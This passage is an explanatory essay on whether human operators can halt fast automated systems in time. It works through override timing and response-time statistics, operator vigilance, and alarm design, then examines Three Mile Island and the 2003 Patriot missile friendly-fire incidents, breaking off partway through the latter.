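# Can a Human Stop a Fast Automated System in Time? Delay and Misread Signals in Human Override

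## The steps of a human override and the time each takes

A human override is when a person halts, cancels or takes over what an automated system is doing. For example, a factory worker presses the red button beside a robot, or a pilot flips a switch to disconnect the autopilot. The need for overrides grew as automatic controllers took over the moment-to-moment adjustments that operators once made by hand with valves and levers. Operators now set targets, watch, and step in when something goes wrong, which engineers call supervisory control.

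Lawmakers and diplomats also rely on human override. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) wrote the framework for human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* partly in response to Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. The debate over autonomous weapons uses the phrase "meaningful human control". One definition, cited in *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), is the capacity to make informed choices within an adequate timeframe. Whether a timeframe is adequate depends partly on whether the steps of an override take less time than is available.

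### From the event to the halt

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors the effect. Finding where delays occur requires dividing this loop into smaller steps. In a hypothetical case, a driverless train is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when its forward sensor detects a fallen tree 400 metres ahead. The train's software classifies the tree as harmless, so the train will stop only if a supervisor in a distant control room stops it.

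| Step | On the train | Seconds (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The sensor registers the tree | 0 |
| Signal to the person | The picture and an alert travel to the control room | 1 |
| Noticing | The supervisor looks at the right screen | 2 |
| Understanding | She sees that it is a tree, and that it lies on this train's track | 2.5 |
| Deciding | She weighs an emergency stop against injuries to standing passengers | 1.5 |
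| Sending the command | She presses the button and the command travels back | 0.5 |
| The machine's reading of the command | The onboard computer identifies a stop command | 0.5 |
| Halt | The brakes take hold | 1 |
| Confirmation | Her screen shows the speed falling | 2 more |

The steps up to the halt take nine seconds in total. Transmission delay, the time a signal takes to travel between machine and person, is a little over one second, though a poor radio link can lengthen it. Response time, the time the person takes to notice, understand, decide and act, is about six seconds.

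The override succeeds if

signal + noticing + understanding + deciding + sending + reading + halt < time available,

where the time available is the interval between the first sign of trouble and the moment after which a stop no longer prevents the harm. At 20 metres per second the train reaches the tree in 20 seconds, and it is tempting to put 20 on the right-hand side. The correct figure is 10. If the brakes slow the train by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 200 metres to come to rest, so they must take hold while 200 metres of track remain. In general, with distance *D*, speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the time available is *D/v − v/2a*.

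Residual action is what a system still does after a stop command, and braking distance is one kind. A trading program leaves orders at the exchange after someone switches it off, and a program on one computer may have started others elsewhere that keep running. Residual action reduces the time a person has to intervene, and the reduction can be steep. At 25 metres per second, a quarter faster, the formula gives the supervisor 3.5 seconds. At 30 the result is negative, which means that neither a person nor an automatic brake could prevent the collision from that distance.

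The steps can overlap, so a supervisor who rests a finger on the button while she is still working out what she sees will take less time than the sum of the steps. A late stop may also be worth something, although the condition above counts only success or failure. If the brakes take hold after 11 seconds, the train reaches the tree at about 6 metres per second instead of 20. Confirmation lies outside the sum when all goes well, but it becomes decisive when the first command fails. A system with ten seconds available for a nine-second override has no time for a second attempt, because the supervisor learns of the failure at second 11, presses again, and gets the brakes at second 13, three seconds too late.

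A train stopped on its track is in a safe state, meaning it can stay there without causing further harm. An aircraft in flight has no safe state within reach, so the person has to take control and keep it. The override time is then measured up to the person's first useful control action. Researchers have measured this interval in drivers and call it takeover time.

### Why an average misleads

Nine seconds needed and ten available looks like a system that works, if only just. But nine seconds is at best a typical figure. Response times vary between people and between occasions, and they vary lopsidedly: nobody responds in less than no time, while someone who is looking the wrong way can take half a minute. A common model for such quantities is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows the ordinary bell curve. Suppose the total time has a median of 9 seconds and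 a spread, sigma, of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The chance that the stop arrives within 10 seconds is then

Φ(ln(10/9) / 0.5) = Φ(0.21) ≈ 0.58,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The stop comes in time in about 58% of cases and late in the other 42%.

The mean of this distribution is 10.2 seconds. The design would pass if judged by the median but fail if judged by the mean, and neither figure shows that 42% of overrides miss the limit. The slowest overrides matter most, and one in twenty takes longer than about 20 seconds. To get 95% of stops in under the limit, the designer would have to bring the median down to 4.4 seconds or double the time available. If the median stayed the same, making people consistent enough to halve the spread would raise the success rate only to 66%.

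The calculation so far assumes that every message is understood correctly. If the supervisor reads the signal correctly 90% of the time and the machine interprets her command correctly 98% of the time, the chance of success falls from 58% to about 51% (0.58 × 0.90 × 0.98). Even with unlimited time, the override would fail in about 12% of cases, because 0.90 × 0.98 is about 0.88.

All these inputs are illustrative, and multiplying them assumes that the failures are independent, which real failures seldom are. A muddled display both slows people down and misleads them, so the late cases and the misread cases are often the same. If they coincided completely, success would stay at 58%. Haste has the opposite effect, because people who hurry make more of their mistakes in the runs that would have been in time. If the failures never coincided, success would drop to 46%. A reliable estimate for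 a real system requires trials of the whole chain, because separate tests of each link don't measure how often the failures coincide.

### Three kinds of misreading

Misreadings can come from the display or the software as well as from human error, and the source determines what needs fixing. If the supervisor's screen labels the train's position from five seconds ago as its present position, she will be wrong even if she reads the screen correctly. She may also misread an accurate display, for example by mistaking a tree for a shadow. Or the software may not do what she meant, as when she presses "hold" to stop the train immediately and the software treats it as an instruction to wait at the next station. More training would help her read an accurate display, but it wouldn't fix the outdated position or the ambiguous button.

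Gaube and colleagues cover the path from machine to person well. They ask whether the relevant cues are available in time and whether the overseer can detect and correctly interpret them. For the path back, they ask whether she has the authority, skill and willingness to act and whether a workable intervention exists. None of these questions neatly covers an authorized command whose meaning has changed by the time it arrives. This problem should be listed separately, because the person who sent the command has every reason to believe it worked.

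A display can hide a failure even when it is accurate and read correctly. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against it. If a tank leaks, for example, a controller can keep the level constant by opening the inlet further and further, and the gauge accurately shows a steady level. The level starts to drop only once the inlet is fully open, and by then most of the time available has gone. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should also monitor what they control for unusual movement, and that they should fail obviously. A machine that someone has to supervise should not decline gradually, although engineers admire that quality in human performance.

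### What silence means

Designers can also change what happens when the person does nothing. In consent mode, the system acts only after a person approves. In veto mode, it acts unless a person objects in time.

If the supervisor with the 51% success rate has a veto over a harmful action, the harm occurs in the other 49% of cases. Under consent mode, the cases in which she is merely too slow only cause a delay. This is a large gain that requires no improvement in the person. Consent mode doesn't offer the same protection against misreading, because someone who misunderstands what she sees can approve a harmful action as easily as she can fail to object to one.

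Requiring a person to approve each action slows a system down. If each approval takes nine seconds, one person can give 400 an hour, and a system that proposes thousands of actions an hour will either wait or push its supervisor into approving them without looking. Waiting can also be dangerous. For an air defence battery with a missile on the way, doing nothing may be fatal. A designer can defend veto mode there, in which the system acts unless a person objects, provided the person has enough time to object. If the time allowed is shorter than the person's response time, the veto is unusable. A two-second veto over a decision that takes six seconds to understand is a clear example of the "illusion of human control" that Gaube and colleagues warn of, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

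Consent mode also depends on the approver's willingness to say no. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. A supervisor with this bias sees the tree on the camera but trusts the "no obstacle" label beside it. The same tendency leads people to assume that all is well because no alarm has sounded. Deferring to the system can be reasonable, because if it is right 99 times in 100, a person who always agrees with it is too, and will be right more often than a colleague who overrules it on weak grounds. But that person will catch none of the system's errors, which is the approver's only purpose. Employers can make this bias worse. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of a system's outputs.

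Telling people to check everything is not a simple solution. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with the computer's help than without it, because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's as well.

### Attention over a long watch

The table's figure of two seconds for noticing applies only to someone who is paying attention, and people do not pay attention for long to a screen on which almost nothing happens.

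The evidence goes back to the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for the blips of German submarines. The National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the observers were well trained and highly motivated, yet missed more blips as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He took up the question in 1943, studied the observers' working conditions and recreated the essential ones in a laboratory, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

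Mackworth's apparatus was a six-inch pointer, like the hand of a clock, that moved around a blank white surface one step per second. On rare occasions it jumped two steps, and the observer had to report the jump. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the rate as 12 jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour's rest between them. One two-hour group also had to listen for a telephone, which rang once, after an hour, with a message to try harder. Another two-hour group had a second board that showed an aircraft heading into a supposed danger zone, and was warned to expect more signals there.

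Detection dropped by about 10 percent within the first 30 minutes, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. The half-hour's rest restored it completely. Waiting for the telephone call made people worse overall, but they improved sharply once it came. The danger zone made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, counts the call as an interruption and groups it with rest and feedback on results as things that helped. Urging people to be especially attentive did not help.

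The 10 percent drop starts from a detection rate that is already poor. Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from three laboratories with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection starts near 85% and ends near 75%. In the other two, it starts around 70% and ends only a little above half. The 90% in the worked example therefore looks generous for anyone more than half an hour into a shift. Responses also slow down. Klein and Feltmate cite a 1958 experiment by McCormack in which response times lengthened over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. So after long monitoring, people detect fewer signals and have less time to act on those they detect. In another 1958 experiment, by Jenkins, a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

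Mackworth's laboratory clock test understates one difficulty of control-room work. People detect rare signals less often and more slowly than frequent ones, and Mackworth's observers had a signal every two minutes or so, while the supervisor of a reliable plant may wait months. But the test may overstate how much detection declines during a shift. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues with complex displays of 6 to 36 sources, in which detection hardly declined over several hours, although observers still missed many signals throughout. Klein and Feltmate also complain of "a degree of unreality" in much of the later work.

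Psychologists also disagree about what declines. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, demand stronger evidence before they report one, or have lapses in attention. A 2021 analysis by McCarley and Yamani found all three. Other researchers applied the same method to a larger set of data and found lapses instead of a loss of ability. The difference matters to designers because a loud alarm will regain the attention of someone whose mind has wandered, but will do much less for someone who has noticed the signal and has learned from long experience that such signals usually mean nothing.

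### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge used findings like these to make an argument about design. An engineer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody knew how to automate, chiefly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Both tasks require practice, which reliable automation gradually takes away.

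Manual skill is the first to fade. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the process swing back and forth. Timing deteriorates without practice, so an expert who has spent years only monitoring may have become a novice again. She also has to take over when something is already wrong. Ordinary actions may not work, and she cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction. She needs more skill and a lighter workload than average at that point, but she has neither.

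Supervisors also lack knowledge of the plant's current state, which takes time to acquire. Operators who control a plant by hand keep a mental picture of what it is doing and what it will do next. Bainbridge observed that they might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture. A supervisor who has to act within seconds has no time to do this. The 2.5 seconds for "understanding" in the table are enough to recognise a tree on a track, but not to diagnose a fault in a chemical plant.

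Monitoring an automated system takes skill, as does taking over from it. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's argument that unskilled monitors would not know what they were looking at, or looking for. But even skilled monitors have what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them. A monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if human judgement was inadequate for the task in the first place, it is unclear how far that assessment can be trusted.

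The five-page paper reports no experiment of its own. Mackworth's curves show a decline and then something like a plateau, so they don't fully support the paper's statement that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. The paper's conclusion still holds, because a monitor who catches three signals in four is useful but not reliable enough to be the only barrier against a rare disaster.

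One remedy is for operators to run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, and another is to practise on a simulator. But a simulator can present only the faults its builders thought of, and the operator is there to handle the others. The less often operators need to intervene, the less they learn from ordinary work, so the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training. That is hard to justify to a company that bought the automation to save on operators. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

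### What an alarm is worth

If people cannot watch for rare faults, a device has to do it and alert them. Bainbridge recommended an automatic alarm with a sound signal, then asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. Even a working alarm has a weakness, because the faults it is meant to detect are rare.

Suppose a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds falsely in 1% of normal checks. Most buyers would consider this alarm excellent. In 100,000 checks, it sounds for 99 of the 100 faults and for 999 of the 99,900 normal checks. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real, so an operator who assumes that an alarm is probably false is right about 10 times out of 11.

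The supervisor's hesitation is therefore reasonable, but it uses up the seconds that the alarm was meant to save. In the ten-second train example, if she spends two extra seconds checking a second camera before she believes the alert, the chance that her stop arrives in time falls from 58% to 41%. If she spends four, it falls to 21%.

Even an alarm that caught every fault would be right only 9% of the time, because the huge number of normal checks produces many false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of real alarms to about half. Designers usually do this by raising the alarm threshold, which leads to more missed faults or later warnings.

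Whether the operator should hesitate depends on how much harm a needless stop does. With ten false alarms for each real one, stopping every time is the better policy if an unchecked fault would do more than about ten times as much harm as a needless stop. A collision clearly would. The operator may still resist, because she will have to explain ten needless emergency stops for each one that prevents harm, and her employer may not have told her that this is the right ratio.

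When the steps of a human override clearly take longer than the time available, there is little reason to route the decision through a person. An automatic stop halts a system as soon as a measured limit is crossed. Bainbridge recommended automatic stops wherever shutting down is simple and cheap, and reserved manual shutdown for processes that can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Between those cases, drilled responses can save time if operators rehearse them often on a realistic simulator. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she held that a reliable automatic response is necessary whatever it costs, and that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

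## Three Mile Island, 1979: an indicator that showed the command instead of the valve

Bainbridge asked for a reliable automatic response wherever people are too slow, and the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania had one. On 28 March 1979, the emergency cooling of its second reactor started automatically about two minutes after a fault. Two and a half minutes later, an operator cut most of it off because he concluded from a gauge that the reactor held too much water. The reactor was actually losing water through a valve that had stuck open, and the leak continued for 2 hours and 22 minutes before anyone closed it off. About half the core melted, although radiation doses outside the plant were small.

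Within days, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) listed six human, design and mechanical failures behind the damage, including the stuck valve and a misleading water level. A presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny took testimony from the operators and reported in October 1979.

### The first two and a half hours

A reactor of this type keeps its cooling water liquid at about 300°C by holding it at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed this second supply to the steam generators stopped. The generators could no longer remove enough heat, so pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened as designed to let off steam, and it should have closed ten seconds later.

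| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | The relief valve opens |
| 8 seconds | The reactor shuts down automatically |
| 13 seconds | The close command goes out and the panel light goes dark, but the valve stays open |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start automatically and inject about 3,800 litres a minute |
| 4½ minutes | An operator stops one pump and cuts the other to under 380 litres a minute |
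| 8 minutes | Operators find that closed valves are blocking the backup supply to the steam generators, and open them |
| 15 minutes | The tank that collects the escaping coolant overfills and bursts its safety disc |
| 73 minutes | Operators switch off two of the four main coolant pumps, which are vibrating badly |
| 100 minutes | They switch off the other two |
| 142 minutes | They close the block valve, a second valve in the same line, and the leak stops |

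The blocked backup supply did little lasting damage, but it distracted the operators during the minutes when the leak was easiest to deal with. Two lights on the panel showed that the supply's valves were closed. A maintenance tag hid one light, and nobody has established why the operators missed the other.

The operators had a little under two hours to close the block valve before the water level dropped below the top of the core and the fuel began to overheat. Transmission delay played no part, because they were standing at the panel and could close the valve by turning a switch. They took 142 minutes to close it, and almost all of that time passed before they understood that the valve was open. Closing it did not end the danger, because the lost water still had to be replaced, and the operators did not restore strong injection for almost another hour.

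### A light wired to the command

The relief valve worked in two stages. Electric current through a coil opened a small pilot valve, which released pressure from behind the main valve and let the reactor's pressure push the main valve open. Cutting the current closed the pilot valve, and the main valve was then supposed to close too.

The valve had already stuck open once, a year before the accident, when the control room had no indicator for it. Engineers then added a light, but they wired it to be lit only while there was current in the valve's coil. The operators took a dark light to mean that the valve was closed, when it showed only that the control system had sent the command to close.

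The light therefore gave no information about the one failure the engineers had installed it to detect. Suppose the valve sticks on 2 of every 100 openings. An operator should put the chance of a stuck valve at 2% both before and after looking at the panel, because the light goes dark whether the valve sticks or not. An operator who takes the dark light to mean "closed" will put the chance near zero, and would be better off with no light.

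In the earlier example of the driverless train, the supervisor gets confirmation when her screen shows the speed falling. A screen that showed only "stop command sent" would repeat the mistake at Three Mile Island. Measuring the command's effect avoids this mistake. The NRC later required US plants to show the position of these valves in the control room, using either a detector on the valve or a measurement of flow in the pipe behind it.

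A similar failure at the Beznau plant in Switzerland suggests how much such an indicator can help. According to a reader's comment on an article by Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, the Beznau operators found their stuck valve in about three minutes because a mechanical indicator in the control room showed its true position. The comment credits an official inquiry but is weak evidence by itself, and the two plants differed in more than their indicators. If the three-minute figure is right, the Beznau operators took about a fiftieth of the time taken at Three Mile Island.

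### Why the operators cut back the cooling

The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit. In normal operation, the pressurizer is the only part of the circuit that contains steam, which sits above the water and cushions changes in pressure. Because the rest of the circuit is full of water, operators can use the water level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole circuit holds.

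This stops being true when the leak is at the top of the pressurizer. Water and steam rush up towards the opening. Pressure falls throughout the circuit until the hot water elsewhere begins to boil, and the steam displaces more water into the pressurizer. The gauge correctly showed the level rising in the pressurizer, but the circuit as a whole was emptying, and no instrument measured the level in the reactor vessel.

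The operators' training made the mistake more likely. It had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, which they called "going solid". Without a steam cushion, a small change in volume can cause a damaging jump in pressure. Edward Frederick, the operator who reduced the injection, told the Kemeny Commission that the fast-rising level had made him think the injection was excessive. Judged by response time alone, his override was a good one, but it turned a minor fault into a serious accident.

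The pumps could have kept up with the leak. In the first 100 minutes the circuit lost about 120,000 litres of water through the valve and a drain line that operators use to lower the level. That is an average of 1,200 litres a minute, about a third of what the emergency pumps had been delivering. The Commission concluded that the accident would have been little more than an inconvenience if the operators had left the pumps on.

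### More than a hundred alarms

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, another operator, told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away because it gave him no useful information. After 11 minutes, an alarm sounded for high water in the basement of the reactor building, a direct sign of a leak.

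The plant's computer printed each alarm in order, which should have let the operators reconstruct what had happened. But the printer fell more than two and a half hours behind and at one point jammed. Hanover College's lecture slide *Three Mile Island* gives its speed as one item every four seconds and the first burst as over 100 alarms in two minutes. At those rates, the printer would have finished only 30 items when the hundredth alarm arrived, and would have printed that alarm 4 minutes and 40 seconds late. A delay of two and a half hours corresponds to a queue of about 2,250 items, so alarms must have kept accumulating long after the first burst. By then, the printout was an accurate record of the plant's condition hours earlier.

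The accident led US regulators to examine how control rooms present information. NRC's *Task I.D* records two of the requirements, that plants review the design of their control rooms and that they install a console showing the most important safety readings together. General limits on alarm rates came later and from another industry. In 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed 275 alarms in 11 minutes. Even if the two operators on duty had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm.

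EEMUA, a British association of equipment users, published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999 and has revised it since. For steady operation, the guide rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes as manageable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. Under its separate scale for the ten minutes after a major upset, fewer than 10 alarms should be manageable and 20 to 100 are hard to cope with. At more than 100, which Three Mile Island reached within minutes, the operator will probably stop using the alarm system.

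The American standard, ISA-18.2, sets similar targets of about 6 alarms an hour, with 12 as the most an operator can manage. It defines an alarm flood as a period that begins when one operator receives more than 10 alarms in ten minutes.

The limits follow from ISA-18.2's definition of an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response, which means the operator must notice, understand, decide and act each time. Ten alarms in ten minutes leave one minute for each, which is enough for a familiar fault but too little for an unfamiliar one. At one alarm in ten minutes, the operator still has time to run the plant. The exact numbers are rules of thumb drawn from industrial experience, and no experiment has shown that performance collapses above ten alarms in ten minutes. A site can also meet the targets by deleting alarms that operators will later need. Under both documents, engineers should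 therefore justify each alarm by the response it requires and suppress those that merely follow from a known event, such as the low-flow alarms of a pump that an operator has just switched off. An average over a quiet month is weak evidence that an alarm system works, since these systems fail mostly during upsets and can also fail silently.

### Were the operators to blame?

Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* disputes the story of operator error, arguing that the operators did what their instructors had taught them. Its author was working at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same type of reactor, and an earlier incident there is good evidence for the argument. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse too, the level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators shut off the emergency injection. They found the open valve after about 20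 minutes, with the reactor at low power and little heat to remove. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both reactors, saw the danger and wrote internal memos asking for clearer instructions to operators. The company still had not sent any when the Three Mile Island accident happened 18 months later.

The company's simulator could not show a rising pressurizer level together with falling pressure, so nobody could have practised for the combination. Metropolitan Edison, which ran Three Mile Island, believed that water in the circuit had boiled during the incident a year earlier, but it did not stress the hazard to its operators. Two separate crews made the same error in the same situation, so the cause is unlikely to be the weakness of one crew.

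The argument against the operators is that they could have detected the leak from other readings. Pressure was falling while the temperature held steady, which should have suggested boiling. One written procedure listed a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the pipe behind the relief valve as a sign that the valve was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F (141°C). The pressure and level in the collecting tank would have confirmed the leak, but those gauges were on the back of the control panel, out of the operators' sight.

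The crew did look at the pipe temperature. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, thought the pipe was hot because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time and because steam had just passed through it. In the first minutes that was sensible. Suppose again that the valve sticks on 2% of openings, and that a properly closed valve still leaves the pipe this hot in 10% of cases. The chance that the valve is open is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.098), or about 17%. But a pipe cools once steam stops flowing through it, so after an hour leftover heat no longer explained the reading. The same temperature was now much stronger evidence that the valve was open, but the crew did not reconsider their early explanation.

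Accounts differ on who finally prompted the operators to close the block valve. Frederick testified that a shift supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it. Others traced it to Leland Rogers, the reactor company's representative, who asked during a telephone conference soon after 6 a.m. whether the valve was shut. Neither man had spent the previous two hours believing that the reactor had too much water. The operators could have used the readings they had, so their training does not excuse everything, but a control room that depends on someone with a fresh view should bring that person in before the change of shift.

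### Response time as a design rule

Nuclear engineers limit their dependence on quick human action when they analyze possible accidents. To show that a plant is safe, they simulate a pipe break or a failed pump and check that the core stays cool. They give "no credit" for operator action during an initial period, which means they assume that nobody in the control room does anything useful in that time. If the core would overheat during that period, they have to add automatic protection.

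Germany and the UK set the period at 30 minutes. The German standard for reactor protection systems, KTA 3501, applies it to accidents the plant is designed to withstand. The UK regulator's Safety Assessment Principles call for automatic protection against fast faults, typically those that need a response in less than 30 minutes. Early editions of the American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, from 1984 and 1994, set separate minimum times for the operator's diagnosis and action, based on how rare the accident was and how many controls the operator had to work. The current edition dates from 2019.

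A no-credit rule would not have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. Under such a rule, engineers assume that operators do nothing helpful. The plant's automatic injection satisfied that assumption, but the rule does not keep operators from doing something harmful in the fifth minute. In its bulletins of April 1979, the NRC separately instructed operators of these reactors not to override automatic safety systems unless leaving them on would itself be unsafe. Operators also had to keep the injection running for at least 20 minutes and until the coolant was 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. German designers built a similar protection into the controls by giving signals from the automatic protection system priority over manual commands. Under either approach, someone must eventually be able to stop the pumps, because cold water injected for too long can put dangerous stress on the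 hot steel of the reactor vessel.

After the initial period, engineers may count on people, but they need evidence that there is enough time. NUREG-1852, the NRC's 2007 guidance on manual actions during fires, asks plants to time a crew carrying out the action. The time available must exceed the demonstrated time by a margin, because a rehearsal cannot reproduce smoke, fear or a slower crew. An expert panel consulted for the guidance favoured a factor of two. In the lognormal model used earlier for the train, with a spread of 0.5 and the demonstrated time as the median, a factor of two gives the crew a Φ(ln 2 / 0.5), or about 92%, chance of finishing in time. A 99% chance would require a factor of 3.2.

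### A curve for the chance of failing to respond

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published the best-known curve of this kind in 1983, in a handbook on human reliability for the NRC. The horizontal axis is *T*, the number of minutes since a compelling signal that something is wrong. The vertical axis is *P*, the probability that the control-room team has still not diagnosed a single abnormal event by then. At 10 minutes *P* is 0.1, and at 30 minutes it is 0.001. Between those two points the curve follows a simple rule,

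*P* = 10^(−*T*/10),

so every further ten minutes makes a failure ten times less likely. On these figures, a design that needs a diagnosis within 10 minutes fails one time in ten, and one that allows half an hour fails one time in a thousand. Errors in carrying out the action come on top.

Swain and Guttmann relied largely on expert judgement, because there are too few real accidents to supply the data, and they allowed for a tenfold error in either direction at 30 minutes. The mismatch between their curve and Three Mile Island is a bigger problem. On the curve, *P* is 0.0001 at 60 minutes and continues to fall slowly. The crew still had no diagnosis after 140 minutes, which should happen less than once in 10,000 such events. Such bad luck is hard to believe, particularly after Davis-Besse. More likely, the curve does not apply, because it starts from a compelling signal, and the most prominent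 signals in that control room indicated a closed valve and too much water.

More recent methods therefore separate lack of time from misunderstanding. IDHEAS-ECA, which the NRC published in 2022, multiplies the chances of avoiding each, as in the train example:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *P*ₜ)(1 − *P*꜀),

where *P*ₜ is the probability that the response takes longer than the time available, and *P*꜀ is the probability that the crew goes wrong even with enough time. If *P*ₜ is 0.001 and one crew in ten misreads the plant, *P* is about 0.101. A valve-position indicator that halved the misreadings would bring it down to about 0.051.

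## Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003: seconds to veto an automatic engagement

American Patriot air defence crews had far less time to act in 2003 than the operators at Three Mile Island, who had almost two hours to close a valve. In March, one crew had about a minute to work out that the missile on their screen was a British Tornado. On 2 April, other crews had only seconds to recognise a similar error involving a US Navy F/A-18. The crews shot down both aircraft, killing the three men aboard.

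A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers watch radar screens. The computer tracks each object in range and classifies it by its flight path and other signs. In semi-automatic mode (consent mode), the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode (veto mode), it fires unless an operator stops the engagement. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

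*Patriot Wars* (John Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He considers the automatic mode reasonable for Safeguard, which would have fought the opening salvo of a nuclear war. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and mistaken identity is far more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. They used it anyway in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles left too little time for anything else. By 2002 it was the default in Army guidance, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

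### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 5,500 metres as it descended towards its base in Kuwait on the way back from Iraq. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the board of inquiry, the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The battery's crew saw its symbol on the screen coming straight at them.

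The programmers had based the classification criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so the criteria were very broad, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have caught the error. In this system, a ground station sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The battery sent the encrypted signal, known as Mode 4, and got no reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger the cockpit warning. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied to any signal during the mission. The battery could also have tried Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition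 aircraft in Iraq used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

The missing reply therefore had an innocent explanation, a failure of the aircraft's IFF, but neither crew could see it. The airmen had procedures for flying home without IFF, but they didn't know they needed them because the cockpit panel, like the dark light at Three Mile Island, gave no sign of the failure. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended a warning that covers every type of IFF failure and a live test with a controller after each take-off.

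The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, much longer than the nine-second override in the driverless train example, but they had little information to check the classification against. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have led them to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The crew believed that they would be killed if they waited, but the board found that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

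The battery's operating mode is uncertain. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided to launch, which fits a mode requiring human consent. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed a wrong identification in semi-automatic mode. But Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic operation. The crew probably approved the shot, in which case the override failed because they misunderstood the situation, and a rule requiring human approval would not have changed the outcome.

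According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but included those rules among the causes, along with the classification criteria and the crew's training.

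### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any battery fired, so they ordered crews to put their launchers on standby but left the engagement software in automatic mode. No missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This added a consent step to a system that otherwise fired unless someone vetoed the engagement.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. According to Central Command's summary, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, reported a missile heading for its own position.

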